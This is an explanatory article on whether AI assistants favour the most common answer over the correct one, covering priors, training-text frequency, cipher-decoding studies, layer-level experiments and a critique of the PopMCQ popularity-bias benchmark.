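# Do AI assistants give the most common answer instead of the right one?

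## What "the most common answer" means, and when it is the right one

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and then train them further to be helpful. The assistants' answers may therefore follow what people write most often, which does not suit everyone. For example, *How to Make Water Safe in an Emergency*, a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, recommends keeping water at a rolling boil for one minute before drinking it, or three minutes at elevations above 6,500 feet (about 1,980 metres). *Global and country-level estimates of human population at high altitude* (Tremblay and Ainslie, 2021) combined maps of population and elevation and counted 219 million people at 2,000 metres or higher, which is 2.88% of humanity. "One minute" is therefore right for about 97 people in 100 and too short for the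 rest. An assistant that gave everyone this answer would look very accurate but would fail a person who had just written that they live at 3,000 metres.

Elevation is a condition here, meaning a fact about the user's case that determines which answer is right. The type of contamination is another, because boiling does not remove fuel or toxic chemicals, and CDC advises people to use a different source if their water contains them. Most practical questions depend on similar conditions, such as which country's tax law applies or which version of a program the user has installed.

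### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are roughly words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) explains that the resulting model takes some text as input and returns a probability for every token that could follow. To produce an answer, the software uses these probabilities to pick tokens one at a time, which is called sampling. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called the temperature has sharpened or flattened them.

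The temperature setting can change how often a model gives its leading answer without changing what the model has learned. Suppose a model gives a one-token answer a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities alone, so the leading answer comes up in about 80 runs of 100. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the figure to about 94. Greedy sampling raises it to 100.

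The later stages of training, called post-training, turn the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then reward it for answers that score well, often by a prediction of what people would prefer (reinforcement learning). The reward stage usually includes a penalty for straying far from the starting model. For this reason, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the process as "redistributing probability mass within the pre-trained distribution". An answer that many people wrote starts out more likely, but the rewards can make a rarer answer more likely than the common one.

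The training text also differs from the internet. Anthropic describes the data for its model Claude Opus 5 as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models, from which it removed duplicates and unwanted material. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens and also lists licensed works, physical texts and the chats of users who allow it. These additions and removals change corpus frequency, meaning how often a word, fact or solution occurs in the training text. Advice that a thousand websites copied from one another may count only once after duplicates are removed, while synthetic text may repeat whatever the model that wrote it tends to give. Outsiders therefore cannot work out a commercial model's corpus frequencies from the web, which limits much of the research on the subject.

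### Three meanings of "most common"

Someone who complains that an assistant gives "the most common answer" could mean the answer that appears most often in the training text, the one that a single model gives most often over repeated samples, or the one that is most common across many models' answers. Each of these is a modal answer, but they come from different sources, and the difference matters. A closely related idea is a model's default, the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt points to another one.

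The answer writers give most often, the answer one model gives most often, and the most common answer across models often coincide, but they can differ. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, up to eight times per model. Carrot made up 92% of the answers for a vegetable, although "potato" appears more often in text. For a cheese, Claude Fable 5 answered gouda all eight times, while cheddar was the most common answer across models. These examples are limited, because carrot is a correct answer and the frequency of "potato" in text doesn't measure how often writers gave it as an example of a vegetable. They still show that one cannot infer writers' most common answer from a model's, or one model's from the most common answer across models.

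Even when the most common answer is the same in the training texts and the model's output, its share can differ. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that post-training amplified the imbalances of opinion in the data it used, so a majority view in those texts made up an even larger share of the model's answers.

If the problem is one model's default, a user can get around it by asking a different assistant. If the models share the default, asking another model adds little and may mislead, because agreement looks like confirmation. If the problem comes from the training text, a developer might correct it by changing the text, but that effort would be wasted if the default came from post-training.

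### When the modal answer makes the fewest errors

Write q for a question, c for the conditions of the case and a for an answer. The probability of an answer to the bare question is then an average over all the conditions that might apply:

P(a|q) = Σ_c P(c|q) · P(a|q,c)

Here P(c|q) is the share of cases in which conditions c hold, among all cases where people ask question q, and P(a|q,c) is the probability of answer a under those conditions. The left-hand side, P(a|q), is the prior, which is the probability of answer a before the details of the case are known.

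Suppose a new version of a programming library renames a command, so the old name works only in the old version and the new name only in the new one. People run the old version in 80% of cases and the new version in 20%. If everyone writing about a version gives the name that works in it, the prior of the old name is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

If the user leaves out the version, the best single reply is the old name, which fails in 20 cases of 100. More generally, as long as each case has one right answer and the authors know it, P(a|q) is also the chance that a is right for a user whose conditions are unknown. Always giving a then fails with probability 1 − P(a|q), so the answer with the highest prior fails least often. A model that sampled the two names in their 80 to 20 proportion would fail more often, because its draw would not match the user's version in 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32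 cases in 100.

Once the user states the version, the relevant quantity is P(a|q,c), which in this example is 1 for the name that works, so an assistant that answers from it makes no errors. An assistant that still answers from P(a|q) fails in 20 cases of 100. All 20 failures are among users of the new version, who get the wrong name every time even though they stated their version. That reply is the best available one when the user leaves the version out, but it is a mistake when the user has said they use the new version.

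Two of the assumptions deserve more suspicion than they usually get. One is that people who write about a given condition get the answer right, when sometimes they don't. The other is that all errors do equal harm. Boiling water for three minutes at sea level wastes two minutes of fuel, while boiling it for only one minute high in the mountains may leave germs alive. About 34 people live below 2,000 metres for every one who lives above. If underboiling does more than 34 times as much harm as wasting the fuel, "three minutes" is the better blanket advice, although it is the rarer answer. An assistant can also avoid the choice by giving both times, as the CDC does in a single sentence, or by asking for the elevation when that is worth the user's trouble.

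In theory, a system that learned by predicting text can switch from P(a|q) to P(a|q,c). In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from an average of the same form, with a hidden "concept" in place of the conditions. A concept might be the pattern of a short biography, in which a nationality follows a name. Their predictor gives the most probable output, which they score as right or wrong, as above. They prove that as a prompt accumulates examples of one concept, the weight of all the others shrinks towards zero, the average reduces to the term for the right concept, and the error becomes as small as it can be. This happens even though prompts look unlike the training text. The proof requires that the concept occurred in training, and that each example adds more information about it than the mismatch between prompt and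 training text removes. It also assumes that the model has fitted its training text perfectly, which no real model has.

By the same reasoning, a rare condition needs clear evidence. If the odds are 34 to 1 against high ground, "three minutes" becomes the more probable answer only when a clue in the prompt is more than 34 times as likely to come from someone in the mountains as from someone on low ground. "I live at 3,000 metres" should easily be strong enough, but a remark about cold weather should not be, so an assistant would be right to ignore that remark.

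Real models can give the wrong answer even when the evidence is decisive. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues this from Bayes' rule. The output with the highest P(output|input) is also the one with the highest P(input|output) × P(output). If only one output fits the input, P(input|output) is zero for every other candidate, so the prior P(output) should make no difference. But a trained network rarely estimates P(input|output) perfectly, so several candidates keep some probability, and the prior favours the more common ones. The paper does not assume that the network literally computes the two factors, and its analysis leaves out post-training. The argument gives a reason to expect a bias towards common answers, strongest where the model is least certain how the details affect the answer, but it does not establish how large that bias is in a current assistant.

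### When the users are not the authors

So far the mix of conditions has been the same among the people who wrote the text and the people who use the assistant, but the two can differ. In the library example, old posts stay online after programmers upgrade, so the old name may still outnumber the new one by 80 to 20 in the text when most users have the new version.

| Users on the old version | Errors: always the old name | Errors: sampling 80 to 20 | Errors: best single name for these users | Errors: name that fits the stated version |
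|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 32% | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | 40% | 44% | 40% | 0% |
| 30% | 70% | 62% | 30% | 0% |

The default answer reflects the versions that writers used, but how often it fails depends on the versions that users run. Once fewer than half of the users run the old version, the default is no longer the best guess. An assistant that answers for the version the user states is unaffected by this shift, which is a good reason to prefer it even where the default currently does well.

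It is hard to measure how far the two groups differ, but the available figures suggest that they do. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined captions in large image datasets, a narrower kind of text than assistants learn from, and found that English captions overrepresent the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and underrepresent African and South American nations. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, video and speech datasets by Longpre and colleagues, in which data from South America made up less than 0.2% on average. OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, reported more than 100 million weekly users in India in February 2026. The mix of users is also changing. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of active users between July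 2023 and June 2026.

None of these figures gives the error rate of a particular answer. A person's country matters for a question about tax and hardly at all for one about long division. It matters indirectly for boiling water. Tremblay and Ainslie note that most people at high altitude live in non-Western countries, and Bolivia has the greatest percentage of its population above 2,500 metres. A default that fails about 3% of humanity therefore fails a larger share of Bolivians. It also seems plausible that unusual cases are more frequent among the questions that reach an assistant than in the population at large, because people with an ordinary case can often follow the standard instructions without asking.

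### What the evidence has to settle

A correlation between an answer's frequency in the training text and a model's answers is weak evidence that frequency causes those answers, because frequent answers also tend to be correct and human raters may well prefer them. For example, a model that copies the majority and a model that has learned the facts about both versions of the library give the same replies to every user of the old version. Better evidence comes from experiments that change the frequency and hold everything else fixed, and from questions for which the frequent answer is wrong.

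Whether the answer changes with the conditions is a separate question, and a researcher can test it without access to the training text by using two prompts that differ in one decisive fact. If the advice stays the same when it should change, it is context-blind, whatever the cause. To pass, the new answer must also be right for the new case, and changing an irrelevant fact should not change the answer.

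Some prompts leave out the fact that decides the answer. A model can handle this by asking for the fact, covering the alternatives, or at least stating what it has assumed. In tests with financial queries, *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) found that models filled a missing fact with a default. This does no harm to users whose case matches the default, but others may get a correct answer to a question they didn't ask, with no sign in the reply that anything was missing.

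## How frequency in the training text affects answers

Some developers publish the text their models learn from, so researchers can count how often a number or fact occurs in it. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups compared these counts with the models' accuracy. The models nearly always did better on common items, but this correlation doesn't show how much of the difference is due to frequency itself.

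### Early counts of numbers and facts

Arithmetic is a useful test because the procedure is the same for common and rare numbers. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters (values adjusted in training) that was pretrained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. The model's accuracy at multiplying by 24 and by 23 differed by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers measured the effect of frequency by subtracting accuracy on the rarest tenth of the numbers from accuracy on the most frequent tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 36% of multiplication problems right overall, and the gap between common and rare numbers was 78 points. On addition problems, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. The gap nearly vanished for converting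 decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. Frequency therefore mattered most where the model was weak. Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times in the training text.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the poet's birthplace. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% on trivia questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000. To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers also looked at people who answered with the background text in front of them. Unlike the models, these people did best on the questions with few documents. The counts were rough, because only about 60% of the documents the researchers checked by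 hand contained relevant information. But counts from five public text collections put the questions in much the same order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so counts from public text may be a fair guide to commercial models too.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a subject appears in training text. On the 4,000 least popular of their 14,000 questions, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 19% right and a far smaller model with 6 billion parameters got 15%, so greater size helped mainly with popular facts. On types of question with few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for a colour.

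That last observation matters more than the accuracy figures, because lower accuracy on rare facts doesn't show why the model failed. It may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but given a more common answer instead. Only the second explanation fits the complaint that assistants give the most common answer instead of the right one.

The largest models now seem to get rare facts wrong more because they fail to recall them than because they never learned them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro stores rare facts nearly as often as popular ones, but recalls the rare ones much less reliably when it answers without reasoning first. A small model, Gemma3-4B, had much larger gaps in what it stored. Kandpal and colleagues had estimated that models might need a quadrillion parameters to answer rare questions well, which now looks too pessimistic,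 at least for storing the facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites work by Yin and colleagues on a possible cause of failed recall, "knowledge overshadowing", in which common knowledge suppresses the recall of related rarer facts.

The link between answers and frequency in the training text also depends on the kind of question. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that models gave to correct answers with how often the matching phrases occurred together in the Pile. The link was strongest for trivia, weaker for exam questions that need some reasoning, and not significant for translation. It strengthened with model size only for trivia. Practical advice mixes recall with reasoning, so the trivia figures probably overstate the effect on much practical advice.

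### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

Researchers can detect displacement with multiple-choice questions that include a popular wrong option, or with tasks that require no factual knowledge. McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict a bias towards common answers, and tested for it with ciphers. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so how common the decoded text is should not affect the answer.

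McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode coded sentences that varied in how likely they were. They started with 100 sentences from a news site ("Are they now building a bridge of their own?"). To make less likely versions, they had a language model replace some words with odd but grammatical ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). They then shuffled all but the first and last words of those versions to make very unlikely sentences ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). GPT-4 decoded the original sentences with 51% accuracy and the shuffled ones with 13%. The coded texts were about equally improbable in every set, and GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of the words in a separate test, so neither the coded input nor poor spelling explains the difference.

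The errors are better evidence than the scores. In another test, the researchers replaced one word of a likely sentence with an implausible word at most two letter edits away. The bridge sentence then ended in "owl", but GPT-4 wrote "own" instead.

| Position in the word | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in the coded text | b | j | y |
| Correct letter, 13 places back | o | w | l |
| GPT-4's letter | o | w | n |
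| Coded letter that would have produced GPT-4's letter | b | j | a |

GPT-4 decoded the word as "own", which people usually write after "of their". Only its third letter is wrong: the coded text has a "y" where "own" would need an "a". The researchers call such answers "regularized", and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave them more often than the correct ones. The same tendency leads models to correct typing errors, which is often what a user wants.

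With a shift of 10, which people rarely use, GPT-4's answers were on average 68 single-character edits away from the correct text, compared with 3 for rot-13. Some were famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The Bayesian argument predicts this for a task that a model has learned poorly.

Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy but into reverse alphabetical order with only 32%, and web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, at 82% and 80%. This suggests that the gap for words is not simply due to working backwards being harder. A user who needs an unusual variant of a common procedure may also get less accurate answers, even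 when the variant is no more complicated.

A later version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), found the same kinds of effect in five models, including Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0. The researchers claim only that unlikely answers are harder for these models, not impossible. Most of their prompts asked just for the answer, and they note that asking a model to work step by step can greatly raise accuracy.

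### Models that reason before answering

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering, which made it an early test of whether reasoning removes the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it several of the same tasks. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. It was about twice as accurate on the most likely sentences as on the least likely, compared with about four times for GPT-4, but the difference in percentage points did not shrink.

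The effect of task frequency shrank more clearly. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare variants, including sorting in either order. The gap returned when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". Rare variants could also require more reasoning even when accuracy barely changed. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters.

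Later tests also suggest that reasoning helps with rare tasks. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared two OpenAI models on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet and is less common in text than the shift cipher. The reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o, but not as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no separate reasoning stage. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), prompts that contained a general strategy for the task helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, possibly because they explained how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. They also helped some weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at its low setting. Models may therefore do worse on rare tasks partly because they lack a procedure, which a prompt can supply. Simple ciphers may be too easy to reveal any remaining effect in the best models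 of late 2026, which are well ahead of all those tested here.

A reasoning model's first guess can still affect its reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such guesses by ending the model's reasoning before it began and collecting 64 immediate answers to each question. When DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, counted letters in words, its most frequent immediate answer was right for 56% of questions, compared with 99% after reasoning. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the figures were 3% and 77%. Reasoning thus corrected most of the wrong guesses, but across three models and three sets of questions, it ran 21% to 43% longer when the guesses were further from the final answer.

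To test cause and effect, the researchers changed the guesses in a smaller version of the model. They fine-tuned it on 50 rewordings of a statement that gave a right or wrong answer to a letter-counting question, and then asked that question. As a control, they fine-tuned it on statements about other questions. Wrong statements lowered its accuracy after reasoning to 83%, compared with 90% in the control, and made its reasoning longer. Correct statements raised accuracy to 77%, compared with 67%, and shortened the reasoning. Repeated text can therefore affect an answer even when the model reasons first. However, most claims are repeated far less densely in pretraining than in this short fine-tuning run. Dang and colleagues also did not trace the models' original guesses to how often those answers appeared in the training text. Their tests cover only numbers and multiple-choice answers, which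 are much easier to score than advice.

### Experiments that change the frequency

In an early causal test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a public web collection, then trained another after deleting every document they had matched to a sample of trivia questions, about 30% of the collection. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the full collection but barely changed on those with few, most of which the original model also got wrong. The deleted documents clearly mattered, but the test removed all support for an answer, so it provides little evidence about what happens when two answers compete and one is merely more common.

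*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) begins with a prompt that describes a musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars, and asks whether this is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The correct answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton.

Their explanation treats each answer as the result of a "key", a learned association that leads to it. Write k_r for the key to the right answer, k_w for the key to the wrong one, and x for the question:

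P(right | x) / P(wrong | x) ∝ [P(k_r) / P(k_w)] × [P(x | k_r) / P(x | k_w)]

The first ratio compares how strong the two associations are overall, and the second compares how well the question fits each of them. The model can give the wrong answer because that answer's association is stronger, because the wording of the question suggests it, or both. The formula follows from Bayes' rule only under the assumption that the model's associations mirror how often things occur together in its pretraining text.

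To test the first ratio, the researchers invented 50 pairs of people, who could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Each pair had four facts that were true of both people and one fact that served as a constraint. The researchers then trained three existing models further on these facts, changing only the last four blocks of layers in each. A dose, d, from 0 to 1 set how unevenly the training exposed the shared facts, and facts that appeared more often with one person appeared less often with the other. For example, if two people both play the cello and both live in Oslo, training at a high dose might mention the cello mostly in connection with one of them and Oslo mostly in connection with the other.

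After training, the researchers used the average log-probability per token to measure how strongly the model preferred one name to the other. They then calculated how much this preference changed when one competing fact replaced the other in the prompt. A value near zero means the switch made little difference. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | d = 0 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.75 | d = 1 | Slope |
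|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The preference grew with every increase in dose in all three models. This is good evidence that exposure causes preference, because the experimenters set the exposure and kept the form of the test questions fixed. But the slope for Ministral-3 is about ten times that for Llama-3.2. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, swapping the facts at full dose changed the ratio between the two names' per-token probabilities by a factor of about 1.8 in Ministral-3, 1.3 in Qwen2.5 and only 1.07 in Llama-3.2. A 7% shift per token would change the answer only if the two names were already almost tied.

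The experiment does not explain why the models differ so much, so it can't predict how large the effect is in any particular assistant. It also measured preferences rather than wrong answers, and brief extra training of a few layers may not affect a model the same way pretraining does.

A strong association does not always produce an error. In a separate test with questions about scientists, Tong and colleagues blanked out one descriptive phrase at a time from the prompt, such as an award or a field of study. This changed the model's preference about as much when its original answer was right as when it was wrong. But the phrases pushed that preference in opposite directions more often when the answer was wrong (19% of pairs) than when it was right (14%). Errors therefore seem to depend on whether a misleading association outweighs the rest of the question, which it often does not.

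### Removing the preference for common words

If frequency causes errors, removing its influence inside a model might correct them. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried this on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 of Mallen and colleagues' questions. At its last step, a model compares its internal state, a long list of numbers, with a stored list for each token, and a closer match gives the token a higher score. The researchers used word counts from Wikipedia text to find a "frequency direction", a pattern in these lists that is associated with common tokens.

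Token frequency had some effect on the failures. In 67% to 82% of them, the model's average state, which contains nothing specific to the question, already gave the wrong token a higher score than the right one. This state also tended to give more common tokens higher scores, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.57. But when the researchers removed the frequency direction from the final state, the right first token got the highest score in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% when they changed the state by the same amount in a random direction.

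This result is consistent with the experiment with fictional people, because the two concern different kinds of frequency. Tong and colleagues changed how often a fact appeared with a person. Ruscio and Thompson removed a general preference for common tokens, and only at the last step. If a model has rarely seen a fact, it may have only weak support for the right answer by that step, and removing the preference for common tokens doesn't strengthen that support. The result is good evidence that a simple preference for common tokens at the last step explains few of these errors, but it is much weaker evidence about how many arose because the right fact was rare in the training text.

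The researchers also raised the score of the right token to a level typical of the model's successes, which put that token first in 83% to 92% of failures. Because this edit uses the right answer, it can help whatever caused the error, so these percentages don't measure the share of errors that have some other cause. The edit often fixed only the beginning of the answer, and the full answer was correct in just 31% to 38% of cases.

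The researchers' strongest evidence against frequency as a complete explanation comes from changing a prompt's layout and instructions while keeping the question the same. For each model, they found 18 to 45 cases in which it answered correctly with one version of the prompt but failed with another. The fact and its answer are equally common in the training text whichever version is used, so frequency alone cannot explain the difference. When the researchers copied the internal state from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the model, the first token of the right answer became the top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases.

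### Where the prior appears in Llama 3

Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, looked for the prior inside Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. In one example, the model was asked to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place. It correctly listed i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then gave the word as "infield", which is more likely than the correct answer, "infidel".

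The researchers measured the prior by asking the model to guess the decoded word before it saw any coded text. They then gave it the real problems and translated the state after each of its 32 layers into scores for possible answers. For most layers, the resulting answers matched the prior on either nearly every question or almost none. The prior therefore seems to be concentrated in certain layers, which suggested that the researchers might be able to reduce its influence without destroying the model's knowledge of the answer.

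Researchers tried several remedies on three tasks: counting repeated letters, decoding ciphers and forming acronyms. The simplest was to add "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. They also fine-tuned the model on each task, changing either all of its layers or just one, and tested it only on problems whose answers did not appear in the fine-tuning examples.

| Accuracy | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
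|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning throughout | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added instruction contains no information about the answer, so the gains in counting and acronyms suggest that the model could already do these tasks better than it had. The instruction hardly helped with ciphers. Fine-tuning helped far more there, but this is harder to interpret because the examples may have taught the model the task as well as weakening the prior. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also tested two tasks in which all the answers are rare, such as multiplying three-digit numbers, and found that fine-tuning helped much less on them. Fine-tuning also changed the pattern of mistakes in counting. The original model did well on multiples of ten and got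 most other numbers wrong, whereas the fine-tuned model simply did worse as the lists got longer.

Direct edits to the internal state failed here as well. Removing a frequency direction raised accuracy on counting to about 20% but lowered it on acronyms to about 7%. Another edit, meant to make the model rely more on the prompt and less on its prior, lowered accuracy on both tasks. The successful fine-tuning took 2,000 to 8,000 examples of a single task with known answers. Such examples are much easier to produce for acronyms than for the varied conditions people give an assistant.

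## Popular wrong answers against little-known right ones

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) built the PopMCQ benchmark in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* to test how models answer when a wrong option is more popular than the right one. It has 12,210 factual questions with four options each. The researchers kept each question and its right answer fixed and varied the popularity of the wrong options.

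### How PopMCQ works

For each question, GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers, ranging from famous to obscure. The researchers measured popularity by Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024, rescaled so that the most popular option in a question scores 1 and an option without a page scores 0. They then tested 22 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on six versions of each question. Random guessing would score 25%.

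| Setting | Wrong options | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three at random | 42.5% |
| Popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% |
| Gradient | Three of decreasing popularity, all more popular than the right answer | 42.4% |
| Direct contest | The most popular one and two of medium popularity | 40.1% |
| Reverse | Three that are less popular than the right answer | 43.3% |
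| None of the above | The most popular one and the two least popular ("none of the above" is right) | 14.5% |

Besides accuracy, Abdallah and colleagues measured popularity bias in three ways. The popularity gap is the popularity of the chosen option minus that of the right answer. The high-popularity selection rate is how often a model picks one of the two most popular options. The third measure is the correlation between how popular the chosen option is and whether it is right. A negative correlation means the model's more popular choices are wrong more often than its less popular ones.

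In one example, the right answer is Marie de' Medici, with a popularity of 0.356, and a wrong option is Marguerite of Valois, with a popularity of 1. Both women married Henry IV of France. The open model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite, which counts as an error and as a high-popularity selection, with a popularity gap of 1 − 0.356 = 0.644. But the model gave Marguerite a probability of only 27.6%, and each option would get 25% by chance, so the choice looks more like a guess than a strong bias toward a famous name.

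### Does popularity cause the errors?

Abdallah and colleagues conclude that models systematically prefer popular wrong options, but much of their evidence follows from the design of the popular trap, in which every wrong option is more popular than the right answer. For example, they took questions that five models had answered correctly without seeing any options, and found that 99.8% of the errors on these questions in the trap went to an option more popular than the right answer. This figure should be about 100% for any model, even one that picks at random.

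The correlation in the trap averaged −0.88, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it is partly a result of the test's design. If every right answer in the test were less popular than every wrong option, with no ties, a model with accuracy p would get a correlation of −√(3p(1 − p)), even with no preference for popular options. That is −0.75 for a model that guesses and −0.86 for one with the average accuracy of 43.8%. The real questions fit this assumption only roughly, but the observed correlation is close to what the design alone would produce.

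The researchers also report that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time in the trap. That figure comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one of the four question sets, where it got 69% of the answers wrong. On the largest set, EntityQuestions, the rate of choosing popular wrong answers in the trap was between 94% and 97% of the error rate for all 22 models, however accurate they were, so it adds little to what accuracy already shows.

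Accuracy across settings is a fairer test, because a model unaffected by popularity would not automatically do worse in the trap. The open models' average accuracy hardly changed. On EntityQuestions, all 22 did better in the trap than at baseline, and their average rose from 44.9% to 51.0%. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous name may have little to do with the question, which makes it easier to rule out. If so, the settings differ in how plausible the wrong options are, as well as how popular.

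Stronger models did show the expected drop. The researchers tested several on MuSiQue, a set of 874 questions that require combining facts.

| Accuracy on MuSiQue | Baseline | Popular trap | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |

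With 874 questions, chance is unlikely to explain Claude's drop of 6.4 points, though it could easily explain the rise of 2.2 points in the reverse setting. The score of OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini also dropped, from 70.1% to 64.5%. These drops are the study's best evidence that popular options mislead models, and they suggest a moderate effect. It is unclear why the smaller models were unaffected, but they may have been guessing on so many of these questions that the choice of wrong options made little difference.

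In the trap, the right answer is always the least popular option, so a model's accuracy and its high-popularity selection rate cannot add up to more than 100%. Claude's accuracy of 58.7% and high-popularity selection rate of 50.5% add up to 109.2%, so at least one of them must be wrong or use a different definition. In the reverse setting, the researchers substituted the baseline version of a question when there were too few unpopular wrong answers. On MuSiQue, the average popularity gap in this setting was slightly above zero, which would be impossible if the right answer were always the most popular option. Comparing the two settings may therefore understate the effect of popularity.

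Abdallah and colleagues also tried to show that popular options displace answers that the models know. When the five models had answered a question correctly without options, they chose the right answer in the trap only 52% of the time. The researchers don't report the models' baseline scores on these same questions, which would have to be much higher for this to be good evidence. One of the models, Gemma-2-9B, got 33.5% of these questions right in the trap, almost the same as its score on all the questions (33.6%). Its choices among lettered options seem to have had little to do with what it knew, so its errors are weak evidence about the effect of popularity.

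The researchers also point out that 29% of the errors in the trap were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse setting. But on EntityQuestions, changes in the other direction were more common. Models were wrong in the trap and right in the reverse setting in 14.2% of cases. Since their average accuracy was about 6 points lower in the reverse setting, they must have been right in the trap and wrong in the reverse setting in about 21%.

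The "none of the above" setting gives clearer evidence that models favor some wrong options over others. Models chose the most popular name 34% of the time and "none of the above", the right option, 11% of the time, which leaves about 27% for each of the two obscure names. Popularity seems to have had some influence, but the models' tendency to avoid "none of the above" mattered more.

### Correcting for popularity

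Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction, PopDebias, which treats a model's probability for an option as the product of a popularity prior and a belief that does not depend on popularity. To reduce the prior's influence, it multiplies each probability by a weight and rescales the results to add up to 1:

weight = 1 − b × (popularity of the option / popularity of the most popular option)

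Here b is the estimated strength of the bias. A small statistical model, fitted on questions with known answers, estimates b from the options' popularity and the language model's confidence. In the researchers' worked example, b is 0.732 and the right answer is C.

| Option | Popularity | Original probability | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.268 | 0.221 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.523 | 0.270 |
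| C | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.722 | 0.298 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.682 | 0.211 |

The correction changes the answer from A to C. A final step moves all the probabilities closer together, which lowers the model's confidence without changing its answer.

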